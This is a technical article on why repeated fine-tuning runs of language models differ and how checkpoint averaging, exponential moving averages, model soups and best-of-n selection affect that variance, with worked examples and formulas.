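# Weight averaging, model merging and checkpoint selection as controls on fine-tuning variance

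## Why repeated fine-tuning runs differ, and three ways to respond

Developers build a language model in two broad phases. In pre-training, a network learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) over trillions of tokens of text, which produces a base model. Fine-tuning then adjusts the base model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what the network computes, on a far smaller set of data chosen to teach particular behaviour. This second phase takes much less computing time. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), which describes an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, reports that the 32-billion-parameter version took about 47 days for the base model and about 9 for everything after it. Developers can therefore fine-tune one base model many times, and the Olmo team ran each later stage repeatedly with different learning rates and other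 settings.

Those later stages are called post-training, and there are usually three. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example responses to prompts, token by token. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it on pairs of responses so that the preferred one becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. DPO doesn't need the separate reward model that older preference training required (*OLMo-Detect*, 2026). Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) has the model generate its own answers, for instance in mathematics, and rewards those that a program verifies as correct. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) introduced RLVR under that name in *Tülu 3*, as the last stage of the Allen Institute's post-training recipe.

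Two runs of any of these stages can share their data, code and settings and still end in two different models.

### What a seed fixes and what it leaves open

A seed is the number from which a program generates its pseudo-random choices. In fine-tuning, most of the starting weights come from the base model and do not depend on the seed. The seed determines the order of the training examples and the starting values of any weights that the recipe adds, such as a new output layer or the small adapter matrices of LoRA (low-rank adaptation, a method that freezes the base model and trains only the adapters). If the recipe uses dropout, which randomly silences parts of the network during training, the seed also determines which parts are silenced. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from sampled answers, and *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) notes that the seed affects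 these as well as the data order.

Which sources of randomness a seed controls depends on the code. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), a study of models that handle images and text, the seed controlled weight initialisation and dropout but was not passed to the data loader, so the runs with all three seeds saw the training examples in the same order. The paper therefore treats its reported spread as a lower bound.

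The bound may be close to the true value. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trained 700 small image classifiers, 100 for each source of randomness or combination of sources. The standard deviation of accuracy (roughly, the typical distance from the average) was 0.23 points when only the initial weights varied, 0.25 when only the data order did, and 0.26 when everything varied at once. If the sources acted independently, their combined effect would normally be larger. Summers and Dinneen attribute this to instability, meaning that training amplifies any difference, however small, to about the same final size. To test this, they changed a single weight by the smallest step that 32-bit arithmetic allows. After three passes through the data, the altered model's accuracy differed from the original's by 10.4 points. Both models eventually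 reached about 90% accuracy, but over many repetitions these one-bit changes produced roughly as much spread as any other source.

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) found a similar pattern in language models, with only five 300-million-parameter models per condition. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0076 with different initial weights, 0.0072 with different data orders and 0.0082 with both. All of these models started from random weights, whereas a fine-tuning run starts from a trained model and usually takes far fewer steps, so small differences presumably grow less.

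Even with the same seed, two runs can produce different models. Computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. On a machine that kept three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 + 4 would come to 1,000 if it added from left to right, because rounding would remove each 4, and to 1,010 if it added the two 4s first. A graphics processor, or GPU, splits sums among many parallel threads, and *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains how the order in which the threads run can change the total. According to *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), developers can force deterministic operations within one GPU type, but training on two different types can still produce models with similar accuracy and very different predictions.

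Runs can also differ because ordinary data loaders change the order of the batches when the number of parallel workers changes. *OPEN-1B* (2026) avoids this with a single data stream that stays the same on any number of devices, so an auditor can replay a training step on one machine.

The hardware's contribution to run-to-run variance seems to differ considerably between studies. In *AQLoRA*, Islam (2026) fine-tuned the 1.4-billion-parameter model phi-1.5 and found a standard deviation of 0.24 accuracy points over three runs with the same seed, against 0.25 over six runs with different seeds. Islam had not enabled deterministic GPU operations, and concludes that the error bars measured variation from execution rather than from the seed. *LODESTAR* (2026), which describes a question-answering system with a component trained by reinforcement learning, suggests a smaller hardware contribution.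 A rerun with the same seed changed the average score by 0.0010, while the standard deviation across three seeds was 0.0054.

Both comparisons use few runs, and Islam's own data show how unreliable variance estimates can be with so few. With three seeds per method, one method's variance looked 71 times as large as the other's, but a fourth seed cut the ratio to 1.9. Still, it seems safest to treat a rerun with the same seed as a new random sample unless the developer has made the whole run deterministic.

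### Three kinds of spread

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model three times, using the same recipe but a different random seed each time. The developer saves the last three checkpoints (copies of the weights at a given step) from each run and scores all nine on the same 1,000 questions. The percentages in this example are invented.

| | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 2 | Checkpoint 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
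| Seed A | 71 | 69 | 70 | 70 |
| Seed B | 74 | 72 | 73 | 73 |
| Seed C | 66 | 68 | 67 | 67 |

Run-to-run variance is the spread between the row averages, which are 70, 73 and 67, with a standard deviation of 3 points. Within-run noise is the spread along a row, which here has a standard deviation of 1 point.

Measurement noise is the error in a score when the weights stay fixed, and the table mostly hides it. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits it into two parts whose variances add. Data noise arises because a benchmark holds only a finite sample of the questions its makers might have asked. Prediction noise arises because a model that samples its answers may get a question right once and wrong the next time. For right-or-wrong scoring with one answer per question, the standard error is

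`SE = √( p(1 − p) / N )`

where p is the accuracy and N the number of questions. At 70% on 1,000 questions, that comes to 1.4 points. On HumanEval, a coding benchmark with 164 questions, it is about 4 points for a model that solves half of them. The data noise does not show in the table because all nine checkpoints faced the same questions, and a different thousand would have shifted the nine scores largely together. For the same reason, Wang warns that a smooth and well-separated training curve is not enough to show that one model is better than another.

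The score of the last checkpoint from a single run includes all three kinds of error. If they are independent, their variances add to 3² + 1² + 1.4², or about 12, for a standard deviation of 3.5 points. Using ten times as many questions would lower it only to 3.2, and removing the within-run noise only to 3.3, but removing the differences between seeds would lower it to 1.7.

Within-run noise in real training can be about as large as in the example. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) found that scores on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, ranged over 1.7 points across the last 30 checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter pre-training run. They also trained 20 models of that size, half with different initial weights and half with different data orders. Benchmarks whose scores varied more across these models also varied more across late checkpoints (R²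 of 0.82 for initial weights and 0.86 for data order). A single run can therefore indicate which benchmarks are unreliable, at least in pre-training, but its within-run noise is a weaker guide to how much the result of a whole fine-tuning run might vary.

Fine-tuning fluctuates partly because good data is often scarce. Developers use small batches to take more steps with it, which makes each step's estimate of the gradient noisier. Block and Zhang (2025) describe in *EMA Without the Lag* how a small error at one token can grow over the rest of an answer, because the model reads its own output as it generates text. The quality of the text can therefore swing during training even when the loss, which scores one token at a time, is low.

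### How far a seed can move a score

Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a 2019 language model, with five seeds on each of 13 tasks from GLUE and SuperGLUE, two standard collections of language-understanding tests. The standard deviation across seeds ranged from 0.07 accuracy points on QQP, where the model must spot duplicate questions, to 18.22 on SuperGLUE's RTE, where it must decide whether one sentence follows from another. The paper calls these figures "variances", but its formula already takes the square root. Taking the root again would wrongly reduce the RTE figure to 4.3 points.

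RTE appears in both collections, and in GLUE its scores averaged 84.0% with a standard deviation of only 0.47. Both versions had about 2,500 training examples, the same batch size and ten passes through the data, but the SuperGLUE runs used twice the learning rate. Those runs averaged 69.6% with a standard deviation of 18.2, almost exactly what three runs near 84.5% and two near 47%, about the level of guessing, would produce. Some of them probably failed outright, though this is an inference from the summary figures. The learning rate may not be the only cause, but the comparison suggests that the effect of the seed depends at least as much on the training recipe as on the task.

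Average accuracy can also stay steady while individual predictions change between seeds. On QQP, where accuracy hardly changed, two seeds gave different answers to 4% of the questions. On GLUE's RTE, they differed on 7%.

In August 2026, *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026) reported the same problem in a much larger and newer model. Kirouane and Petrocheilos wanted models that reason in Greek, and they had compared several datasets and training schedules before they checked how much the score varied with the seed alone. For this check, they trained LoRA adapters three times on Alibaba's 36-billion-parameter Qwen model, which uses about 4 billion parameters per token. Each run made one pass over Greek reasoning examples, and the seed set the adapters' starting values and the data order. The model always gave its most likely answer, so random sampling did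 not add to the variation in scores.

The three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on a 1,000-item Greek test, a range of 7.7 points and a standard deviation of 4.4. Kirouane and Petrocheilos put the test's sampling error at ±3.4 points and call the training spread roughly twice as large, but they are comparing a full range with the half-width of an interval. If ±3.4 is a conventional 95% interval, the standard deviation from sampling is about 1.7 points, and the standard deviation across seeds is about two and a half times as large.

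Three runs give only a very rough estimate of the standard deviation, and the study reports a 95% interval of 2.3 to 27.7 points. Even the lower end exceeds 1.7, so the qualitative finding probably holds for this recipe, but the 4.4-point estimate can't be assumed to apply to others. The seed range was larger than every data and recipe effect the pair had measured, so they withdrew five conclusions. They estimated that reliably testing their largest difference, 6.3 points, would take about 11 seeds per recipe, and that testing a difference of 3.2 points would take about 40.

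The low run scored 35.6 on logic, against 56.2 and 54.0 for the other two, and left out the requested answer line on 41% of items, against 10% and 3%. Kirouane and Petrocheilos interpret this more as an occasional failure than as random variation in both directions. All three models reasoned in Greek at similar length (a median of 132 to 152 words), so a seed can disrupt one property of a model without affecting another.

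### Three responses and what they cost

The mildest response works inside a single run. A checkpoint average takes the mean of m checkpoints, weight by weight:

`θ_avg = (θ_1 + θ_2 + … + θ_m) / m`

Here θ stands for the full list of a model's weights. An exponential moving average (EMA) does the same continuously, with an update after each training step t:

`μ_t = (1 − α) · μ_(t−1) + α · θ_t`

The constant α is small, and the influence of older steps shrinks geometrically. With α = 0.01, the weights from 100 steps ago have about 37% of the influence of the newest. An EMA needs one extra copy of the weights in memory, and a plain checkpoint average needs m saved copies on disk. Neither needs further training. Both operate along a row of the table above and use no information from other seeds.

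A soup averages across rows. The developer fine-tunes k models from the same base and takes the mean of the results:

`θ_soup = (θ_run1 + θ_run2 + … + θ_runk) / k`

*Model soups* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) proposed averaging the weights of several fine-tuned models, where the usual practice is to keep the best one and discard the rest. Its soups combined models trained with different learning rates and other settings. A soup whose members differ only in their random seed is a seed soup. Both are forms of model merging, the general name for combining the weights of several models into one. A soup of k models requires k training runs, but a developer who has already searched over settings can reuse the runs from that search.

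Averaging two working networks produces a working network only if performance holds up along the straight line between their weights. A drop in performance along that line is called a barrier. The shared starting point matters because models fine-tuned from the same base tend to end up in the same low-error region, without a high barrier between them.

People sometimes confuse soups with ensembles. An ensemble keeps all k models, runs each of them on the input x, and averages their outputs:

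`ensemble: ( f(x, θ_run1) + … + f(x, θ_runk) ) / k`

`soup: f(x, θ_soup)`

The ensemble never mixes weights, so barriers do not affect it, but it needs k models in memory and k times the computation at every use. A soup needs only the memory and computation of one model. Wortsman and colleagues tested both methods with 72 fine-tuned versions of CLIP, a model that links images and text. On the image benchmark ImageNet, the ensemble reached 81.2% and the equal-weight soup 80.0%. On five altered versions of the test, the soup did better, with 51.5% against 50.8% for the ensemble. A soup therefore approximates an ensemble with less computation and is sometimes the better model, although it computes a different function.

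The last response, best-of-n selection, leaves the weights as they are:

`keep θ_i for the i with the highest Score(θ_i), i = 1 … n`

Selecting the best of n models requires n evaluations. Checkpoints from one run need no extra training, whereas choosing among n seeds also requires n training runs. The selected model's score on the questions used to choose it tends to overstate its performance. Selection can also be combined with averaging. In a greedy soup, which Wortsman and colleagues prefer to the equal-weight kind, a model joins the average only if the score on held-out data does not fall.

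Any of these methods may raise the score a developer publishes. To find out whether it also makes the outcome less variable, someone has to repeat the whole procedure with new seeds, including the averaging or selection, and compare the spread of the outcomes with the spread of single runs. If one Greek run in three really does fail, all three runs would fail only one time in 27, so choosing the best of three would make the outcome far more dependable. If the three models had been equally good and their scores had differed only through measurement noise, the same choice would have raised the reported score but given the developer a model no better than one picked at random.

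## What averaging weights can cancel in theory

Averaging the weights of several models keeps what they have in common and shrinks their differences. Checkpoints from one run share the seed's effect on that run as a whole, while runs with different seeds share only the base model, the data and the recipe. A short variance calculation gives the spread that each kind of average leaves, but it relies on assumptions about neural networks that hold only some of the time.

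### One checkpoint as a sum of three parts

Consider a single weight in the network. Its value at checkpoint t of run r is

`θ_(r,t) = c + b_r + w_(r,t)`

Here c is the common centre, the value the recipe produces on average over all possible seeds. The run offset b_r is the difference between run r's own average and c, and its variance across seeds is σ_b². The within-run fluctuation w_(r,t) is the remaining deviation at checkpoint t, with variance σ_w².

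Any set of numbers can be split up like this, but the calculation also assumes that the offsets of different runs are independent, which separately drawn seeds ensure. The fluctuations must be independent of the offsets and of one another, and the centre must stay fixed while the developer collects checkpoints. If the model is still improving, the average lags behind the newest weights.

Independent variances add, so a single checkpoint has variance σ_b² + σ_w². If a developer averages m checkpoints of one run, all of them share the same offset b_r, so the average keeps it at full size. The m fluctuations sum to a variance of mσ_w², and dividing the sum by m divides its variance by m², which leaves σ_w²/m. In a soup of k final checkpoints, each member has its own offset and fluctuation, so both variances shrink by a factor of k. A developer can also average m checkpoints within each of k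 runs and then average the results.

The last column below sets σ_b² = σ_w² = 1, m = 10 and k = 3.

| Model | Variance left | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Single checkpoint | σ_b² + σ_w² | 2.0 |
| Average of m checkpoints from one run | σ_b² + σ_w²/m | 1.1 |
| Soup of k final checkpoints | (σ_b² + σ_w²)/k | 0.67 |
| Soup of k checkpoint averages | σ_b²/k + σ_w²/(km) | 0.37 |

These formulas follow mathematically from the assumptions. In the example, averaging ten checkpoints from one run removes 90% of the within-run variance, but the total falls only from 2.0 to 1.1. Averaging a thousand would bring it to 1.001. Averaging the final checkpoints of three separate runs reduces the total more than either, but requires two more training runs.

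The ranking depends on the ratio of the two variances. An average of ten checkpoints leaves less variance than a soup of three runs when σ_b² is below about 0.35 σ_w². A developer who wants to choose between them by variance has to estimate both variances.

Heineman and colleagues define a measure of seed noise that is close to σ_b. They average each run's scores over its last n checkpoints and take the standard deviation of those averages across runs. Its square estimates σ_b² + σ_w²/n, so it still includes 1/n of the within-run variance. In the invented scores for seeds A, B and C, the row averages had a variance of 9 and the scores along each row had a variance of 1. With three checkpoints per row, the estimated variance of the run offsets is 9 − 1/3, or about 8.7, so averaging checkpoints would hardly help this developer.

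If one run goes badly wrong, its offset is large, and averaging checkpoints along that run keeps that offset. *GRAIN* (2026), a paper on instability in fine-tuning, makes the similar point that averaging along a run can fail when the local basin (a connected region of low loss) is itself degenerate. The weak Greek run described earlier may be such a case. If its last several checkpoints had already stopped writing the answer line, their average would probably have omitted it too.

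### Why nearby checkpoints count for less

In *MaP*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025) use almost the same model to justify averaging checkpoints during pre-training. They treat each checkpoint as ideal weights plus random noise, and conclude that averaging N checkpoints divides the noise variance by N. The ideal weights belong to one training run, so averaging its checkpoints reduces only σ_w², not the run offset.

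Even for σ_w², a factor of m is often too generous. Each checkpoint starts from the one before it, so a fluctuation present in one is likely to be partly present in the next. Suppose that any two fluctuations in the window have correlation ρ. The variance of their sum then contains m variances of σ_w² and m(m − 1) covariances of ρσ_w². Dividing by m² gives

`variance left within the run = σ_w² · [1 + (m − 1)ρ] / m`

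For ten checkpoints, this is 0.10 σ_w² if ρ is 0, 0.19 σ_w² if ρ is 0.1 and 0.55 σ_w² if ρ is 0.5. As m grows, the expression approaches ρσ_w², so if ρ is 0.5, no number of checkpoints can reduce it below half of σ_w². In the worked example, ρ = 0.5 raises the variance of the checkpoint average from 1.1 to 1.55, and that of the soup of checkpoint averages from 0.37 to 0.52. The variance of the soup of three final checkpoints stays at 0.67 because its members come from different runs.

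Wang and colleagues derive the same correction in an appendix. They then set the correlation to roughly zero, arguing that their checkpoints are billions of tokens apart and that correlations along a training run fade exponentially. That may be reasonable in pre-training, but a fine-tuning run can end long before a billion tokens, so the argument doesn't automatically apply to fine-tuning.

*Guidance as Variance Matching* (2026), a paper on diffusion models, offers a simple way to think about how far apart averaged checkpoints should be. It approximates a network in training as an exponential moving average over its training batches, in which each step retains a fraction λ of what came before. The averaging length is L = 1/(1 − λ) steps. Under this approximation, the correlation between two checkpoints d steps apart late in training is λ^d, or about 0.37 at d = L and 0.05 at d = 3L.

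Under this model, averaging ten checkpoints spaced L/10 steps apart reduces the variance by a factor of only about 1.4. Spacing them L steps apart reduces it by a factor of 5, and 3L steps by a factor of 9. Saving checkpoints more often within the same stretch of training therefore reduces the variance little further. With wider spacing, however, the older checkpoints come from a less trained model.

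The moving-average model also shows that the distinction between offset and fluctuation is somewhat arbitrary. In this model, the effect of every batch eventually disappears, so checkpoints far enough apart behave like independent models and there is no permanent run offset. A short fine-tuning run may end long before that happens. A fluctuation that outlasts the averaging window looks the same as an offset to the developer, and averaging within the window cannot remove it.

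### Why the average can also score better

Averaging often raises the score as well as steadying it, and the reason is the shape of the loss. Near a minimum, a smooth loss looks roughly like a bowl. Let θ̄ be the average of k models, g the slope of the loss at θ̄, and H its Hessian, the matrix that records how sharply the loss curves in each direction. If the loss L is exactly quadratic, the loss of member i is

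`L(θ_i) = L(θ̄) + gᵀ(θ_i − θ̄) + ½ (θ_i − θ̄)ᵀ H (θ_i − θ̄)`

Now average both sides over the members. Their deviations from θ̄ sum to zero, so the slope term disappears:

`mean of L(θ_i) = L(θ̄) + ½ · mean of (θ_i − θ̄)ᵀ H (θ_i − θ̄)`

The members' mean loss exceeds the loss of the weight-averaged model by half the mean of the curvature term. This relation is exact for a quadratic loss and a second-order approximation for a real network. *Generalized Negative Correlation Learning for Deep Ensembling* (2020) uses the corresponding relation for models' outputs, where the extra term is half the trace of the product of the Hessian and the outputs' covariance.

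Suppose a model has one weight, θ, and a loss of θ². Models at −1 and 2 have losses of 1 and 4, for a mean of 2.5. Averaging their weights gives a model at 0.5, whose loss of 0.25 is lower than either of theirs. Models at 1 and 3 have losses of 1 and 9, for a mean of 5. Their average, at 2, has a loss of 4, which is below the mean but above the better model's loss. When the loss is bowl-shaped, the averaged model's loss is never higher than the models' mean loss, but it can be higher than the best model's. Wortsman and colleagues note the same limit for soups of two models.

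For one weight with curvature 1, the identity gives a model's expected loss as the loss at the common centre plus half the model's variance around that centre. The variances in the table therefore give a noise penalty of 1.0 for a single checkpoint, 0.55 for the ten-checkpoint average, 0.33 for the soup and 0.18 for the soup of averages.

Averaging checkpoints from one run can improve the expected loss considerably by removing within-run noise, but a run with a different seed will still end up just as far from the mean across seeds.

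### When the straight line stays low

All of this supposes that the models lie in the same bowl. If the loss curves downward along the line between two models, the curvature term changes sign and the average is worse than its members. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, turned this into a test. They copied a network at some point in training, trained the two copies with different data orders and image augmentations, and measured the error at 30 evenly spaced points on the line between the results. The barrier is

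`barrier = highest error on the line − ½ · [error(θ_1) + error(θ_2)]`

They called the models linearly mode connected if the barrier was close to zero, and in practice accepted anything below 2 percentage points.

When the copies separated at the very start of training, only the smallest image classifier passed. For the others, the error on the line rose to the level of guessing, even though both copies had begun with identical weights. Sharing an early stretch of training before separating allowed copies of the larger networks to pass. The first 3% of training was enough for ResNet-20, a small image classifier, and about the first 20% for the larger ResNet-50. Copies that separated later also had less time to drift apart. To test whether this explained the result, Frankle and colleagues gave every pair in two of the smaller networks a full-length training run after the split, and the barriers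 hardly changed.

Averaging unrelated networks is difficult partly because many different sets of weights can produce the same function. For example, if a network outputs the product of its two weights, the settings (1, 3) and (3, 1) both give 3, but their average, (2, 2), gives 4. Similarly, reordering the neurons in a layer of a real network, along with their connections, leaves its function unchanged. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) explains that linear connectivity typically requires either a shared early trajectory or a permutation that lines up the neurons. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, note that merging models from different bases needs such an alignment, so they merge only models that share a base.

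A common base also keeps the models close together, because fine-tuning usually moves the weights only a little. For two models separated by d = θ_1 − θ_2, this means ‖d‖ is small. The gap in the quadratic identity is then ⅛ dᵀHd. Even if the loss is not quadratic, it can be proved that the midpoint's loss exceeds the members' mean by at most β‖d‖²/8, provided the loss nowhere curves downward more steeply than some constant β. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, uses a similar bound to explain why a shared starting point matters.

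But the bound describes the worst case, and distance is a poor guide to the barrier in language models. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of networks that differed only in one small disturbance to the weights. The final distance between the two networks strongly predicted the barrier in small image classifiers, but predicted little or nothing about it in fine-tuned language models.

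Starting from a shared, heavily trained base does not guarantee low barriers either. Kwok and colleagues found pre-trained networks to be orders of magnitude more stable than randomly initialised ones. But when they fine-tuned versions of the language model BERT on two language-understanding tasks, the version with the most pre-training (2 million steps, against 20,000 and 200,000) had the largest barriers. OLMo showed a similar pattern on grade-school mathematics problems. Kwok and colleagues suspect that the base had overfitted to its pre-training data and become brittle, but they did not test this. Aligning the neurons did not lower the barriers in their image classifiers, which suggests that networks from the same starting point can come to differ in what they compute, not just in how their neurons are ordered.

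Seeds alone can have this effect. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, found that BERT models with the same fine-tuning recipe and different seeds could fall into separate basins with barriers between them. They also give a definition of a basin that suits soups of more than two models. For any mixing weights α_i that are non-negative and sum to 1, the loss must satisfy

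`L(Σ α_i θ_i) ≤ ε + Σ α_i L(θ_i)`

where ε is a small tolerance. The condition covers the whole region between the models. Checking every pair is not enough, since a soup of three lies inside the triangle they form, and the loss can rise there even when all three edges are low.

The learning rate affects both the size of the potential gain and the risk of leaving the basin. Zhang, Theus and colleagues (2025), in *How does the optimizer implicitly bias the model merging loss landscape?*, summarise the randomness of training as an effective noise scale:

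`noise scale = η / [B(1 − μ)]`

Here η is the learning rate, B the batch size and μ the momentum, which sets how strongly past gradients influence the next step. In image classifiers, the gain from merging rose with the noise scale up to a peak, then fell. On the image benchmark CIFAR-100, pairs of models trained at a learning rate of 0.2 gained a median of 1.2 points from merging, compared with 0.2 points for pairs trained at a rate of 0.01, although the individual models were about equally accurate. Merging failed when the learning rate was too high. A small two-layer language model also merged better after training at a higher rate.

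The quadratic identity may explain the rise. Noisier training leaves the models further apart, which increases the curvature term, so averaging can help more as long as the models stay in one bowl. Once they leave it, that distance hurts the average. Wortsman and colleagues saw barriers mainly between models fine-tuned at high learning rates. Their greedy soup usually leaves such models out because they also score worse on their own.

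Merged performance also rises and then falls with the learning rate when the models were trained for different tasks. In *CABS+* (2026), it peaked at a fine-tuning learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and declined at 5 × 10⁻⁵. *A Unified Generalization Framework for Model Merging* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) derives a bound with two opposing terms. A higher learning rate or more training steps reduce the error on the training data, but a penalty for sensitivity to individual training examples grows with the number of steps and the square of the learning rate. The theory covers averages of models for different tasks, so it supports the general shape of the curve more than any particular learning rate for a seed soup.

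### From weights to behaviour

Even within a single loss basin, how much models' outputs vary depends on the directions in which their weights differ, as well as the size of the differences. Models can differ widely along some directions with almost no effect on their outputs, while a small change along others alters many answers. Accuracy complicates this further because an answer flips from wrong to right at a threshold. Kwok and colleagues note that even networks with no barrier between them can perform differently on individual examples.

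Ensembles avoid part of this problem, since they average outputs directly. For squared error, their expected error splits exactly into a squared bias, a variance and a covariance. According to *A Bias-Variance-Covariance Decomposition of Kernel Scores for Generative Models* (2023), squared error was, to its authors' knowledge, the only loss with an exact split of this kind. Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, extend it to averages of m models' weights:

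`expected error = bias² + variance/m + covariance · (m − 1)/m + O(Δ²)`

Variance here means the spread of one model's predictions across training runs, and covariance measures how much two members' predictions deviate together. The last term comes from averaging weights instead of outputs. It grows with the square of Δ, the largest distance between a member and the average, so the averaged model matches the ensemble less closely as the members move apart.

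The variance calculation from the start of the section is a special case of this formula. For checkpoints of one run, the variance is σ_b² + σ_w² and the covariance is σ_b² + ρσ_w². Substituting these gives the earlier result, σ_b² + σ_w²[1 + (m − 1)ρ]/m. The covariance includes σ_b² because checkpoints of one run share the same run offset, and this term disappears from the covariance when the models come from independent runs.

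Ramé and colleagues tested this by comparing 60 models from separate runs with 60 checkpoints of one good run, on a kind of image absent from the training data. The best single model was about equally good in both groups. As they averaged more models, the average from separate runs outperformed the average from the single run. This advantage held only with a shared starting point and moderate training settings. With extreme settings, the average could be worse than the individual models. A developer therefore wants models that make different mistakes but stay close in weight space, and these aims conflict.

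Wortsman and colleagues estimate the remaining difference between a soup and an ensemble of two models. For an equal mix, it is approximately

`soup loss − ensemble loss ≈ ⅛ · (D − C)`

C is the curvature of the soup's loss along the line between the two models, and upward curvature favours the soup. D measures how much the models' output scores disagree, and it favours the ensemble. D is small when the models are similar or the soup is confident. The estimate tracked the measured differences well once the highest learning rate was excluded. However, a soup of 20 models that differed only in their seed did not improve calibration (the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right) as ensembles do.

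### Shared errors and split traits

Averaging moves a model towards the common centre, which may itself be wrong. If the training data contain a systematic mistake, or a reward accepts a certain kind of wrong answer, every run is likely to learn it. The error is then part of c, and averaging more runs does not remove it. In the formula of Ramé and colleagues, this error is the bias term, which is not divided by m. They demonstrate this on coloured digits whose colour goes with one label in training and the opposite label in the test. Averaging weights did not help, because the models had all learned to rely on colour.

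By contrast, averaging can largely remove traits that only some runs acquire. In *Fuse to Forget*, Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava (2023) fine-tuned six BERT models to classify film reviews and planted a different artificial shortcut in each model's training data, such as a special token that gave away the label. Each model learned its own shortcut almost perfectly. The average of the six models performed near chance on the shortcut tests but classified ordinary reviews better than the individual models did. When two models shared one shortcut and each also had one of its own, their average kept the shared shortcut, with a small drop in accuracy, and mostly lost the others.

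These models had different training data, so the experiment does not show what a seed soup would do. But Juneja and colleagues found that differences in seed alone can lead to different strategies. When judging whether one sentence follows from another, some of their models relied on the words the sentences shared, while others were sensitive to syntax. Averaging across such groups may run into a barrier. Even without a barrier, the average may lose a useful skill or a fault that many single runs have.

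Averaging can reduce the variance of the weights without making a model's behaviour more predictable. Suppose, hypothetically, that half of all seeds produce a model with some trait, and that a soup has the trait only if more than 60% of its members do. A soup of three then needs at least two such members, which happens half the time. The variance of the weights has fallen to a third, but the trait is as unpredictable as in a single run. In soups of 30, the trait appears only about one time in ten, so the outcome is more predictable, but the trait is much rarer than in single runs.

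## Experiments that average checkpoints from one run

In 1988 David Ruppert proposed averaging the points that a noisy optimiser visits, and in 1992 Boris Polyak and Anatoli Juditsky developed the theory. Izmailov and colleagues applied the idea to modern neural networks in their 2018 paper *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization*, calling it stochastic weight averaging (SWA). Late in training they held the learning rate constant or cycled it, so that the network kept moving around a region of low loss, and they took the simple mean of the weights it passed through. They argued that this mean lies nearer the middle of a broad low-loss region than the individual points do. An exponential moving average (EMA) is a similar method that keeps a running average of the weights, and Block and Zhang describe it as the most popular averaging scheme in deep learning.

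An experiment on checkpoint averaging can measure whether scores along one run become smoother, whether they rise, or whether runs with different seeds end with closer scores. Only the last directly measures run-to-run variance. Block and Zhang, and the teams that have tested checkpoint averaging in pre-training, report smoother curves and higher scores but do not report the spread between seeds.

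### The noise floor and the lag

Block and Zhang wanted to reduce the swings in text quality that small fine-tuning batches cause. An EMA does this but also slows progress. They explain both effects with the noisy quadratic model, a very simple model of training.

Take a single weight θ and a loss of ½a(θ − θ\*)², where θ\* is the best value and a is the curvature. Each training step follows the gradient plus some random noise:

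`θ_(t+1) = θ_t − η · [a(θ_t − θ*) + noise]`

Here η is the learning rate. Let D be the distance from the starting weight to θ\*, σ² the variance of the noise, and T the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. When the steps are small, the expected squared distance between the final weight and θ\* is

`e^(−2aT) · D² + (ησ²/2a) · (1 − e^(−2aT))`

(Block and Zhang's statement of this result omits the ½, but their covariance formula includes it.) The first term comes from the starting point and fades exponentially. The second comes from noise. Each step pulls the weight slightly towards θ\* but also shifts it randomly, and the two effects eventually balance at ησ²/2a. Further training at the same learning rate cannot bring the error below this noise floor.

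A lower learning rate reduces the floor, which is one reason developers usually let the rate decay towards the end of a run. But it also slows training, because a run needs T/η steps to reach a given T. Averaging lets developers keep a high learning rate and remove the noise afterwards. In their theory, Block and Zhang use an equal average over the whole run as a stand-in for the EMA. The noise in this average shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/T, but the average lags because it includes the early weights, which were far from θ\*.

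The table below gives an example with a = 1, D = 10 and a noise floor of 1. In each cell, the first number is the squared distance from θ\* to the mean result over many reruns, and the second is the variance across those reruns. Their sum is the expected squared error. The last column shows the corrected average described below.

| Run length (aT) | Latest weights | Average of the whole run | Corrected average |
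|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.5 + 0.86 | 40.0 + 0.34 | 0 + 2.0 |
| 10 | 0 + 1.0 | 1.0 + 0.17 | 0 + 0.20 |
| 100 | 0 + 1.0 | 0.01 + 0.02 | 0 + 0.02 |

In the short run, the average has the smallest variance but the largest error, because early weights still make up much of it. In the long run, it is about 30 times as accurate as the latest weights.

These are variances across runs, so the model seems to imply that averaging checkpoints within each run can make reruns agree. This is because every rerun in the model approaches the same θ\*, without the lasting run-specific offset that the earlier variance decomposition allows for.

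### Adding back the distance travelled

The size of the lag can be estimated from the run itself. The weight moves faster the further it is from θ\*, so the total distance it has travelled reveals how far away it was on average. Adding up all the steps gives

`θ_T − θ_0 = aT · (θ* − average of θ) + accumulated noise`

Dividing by aT leaves the gap between θ\* and the average, plus some noise, and that gap is exactly the lag. Block and Zhang therefore add it back:

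`corrected average = average of θ + (θ_T − θ_0) / (aT)`

They prove that this is the maximum-likelihood estimate of θ\*. It is unbiased, and no other unbiased estimate from the same run has a smaller expected squared error.

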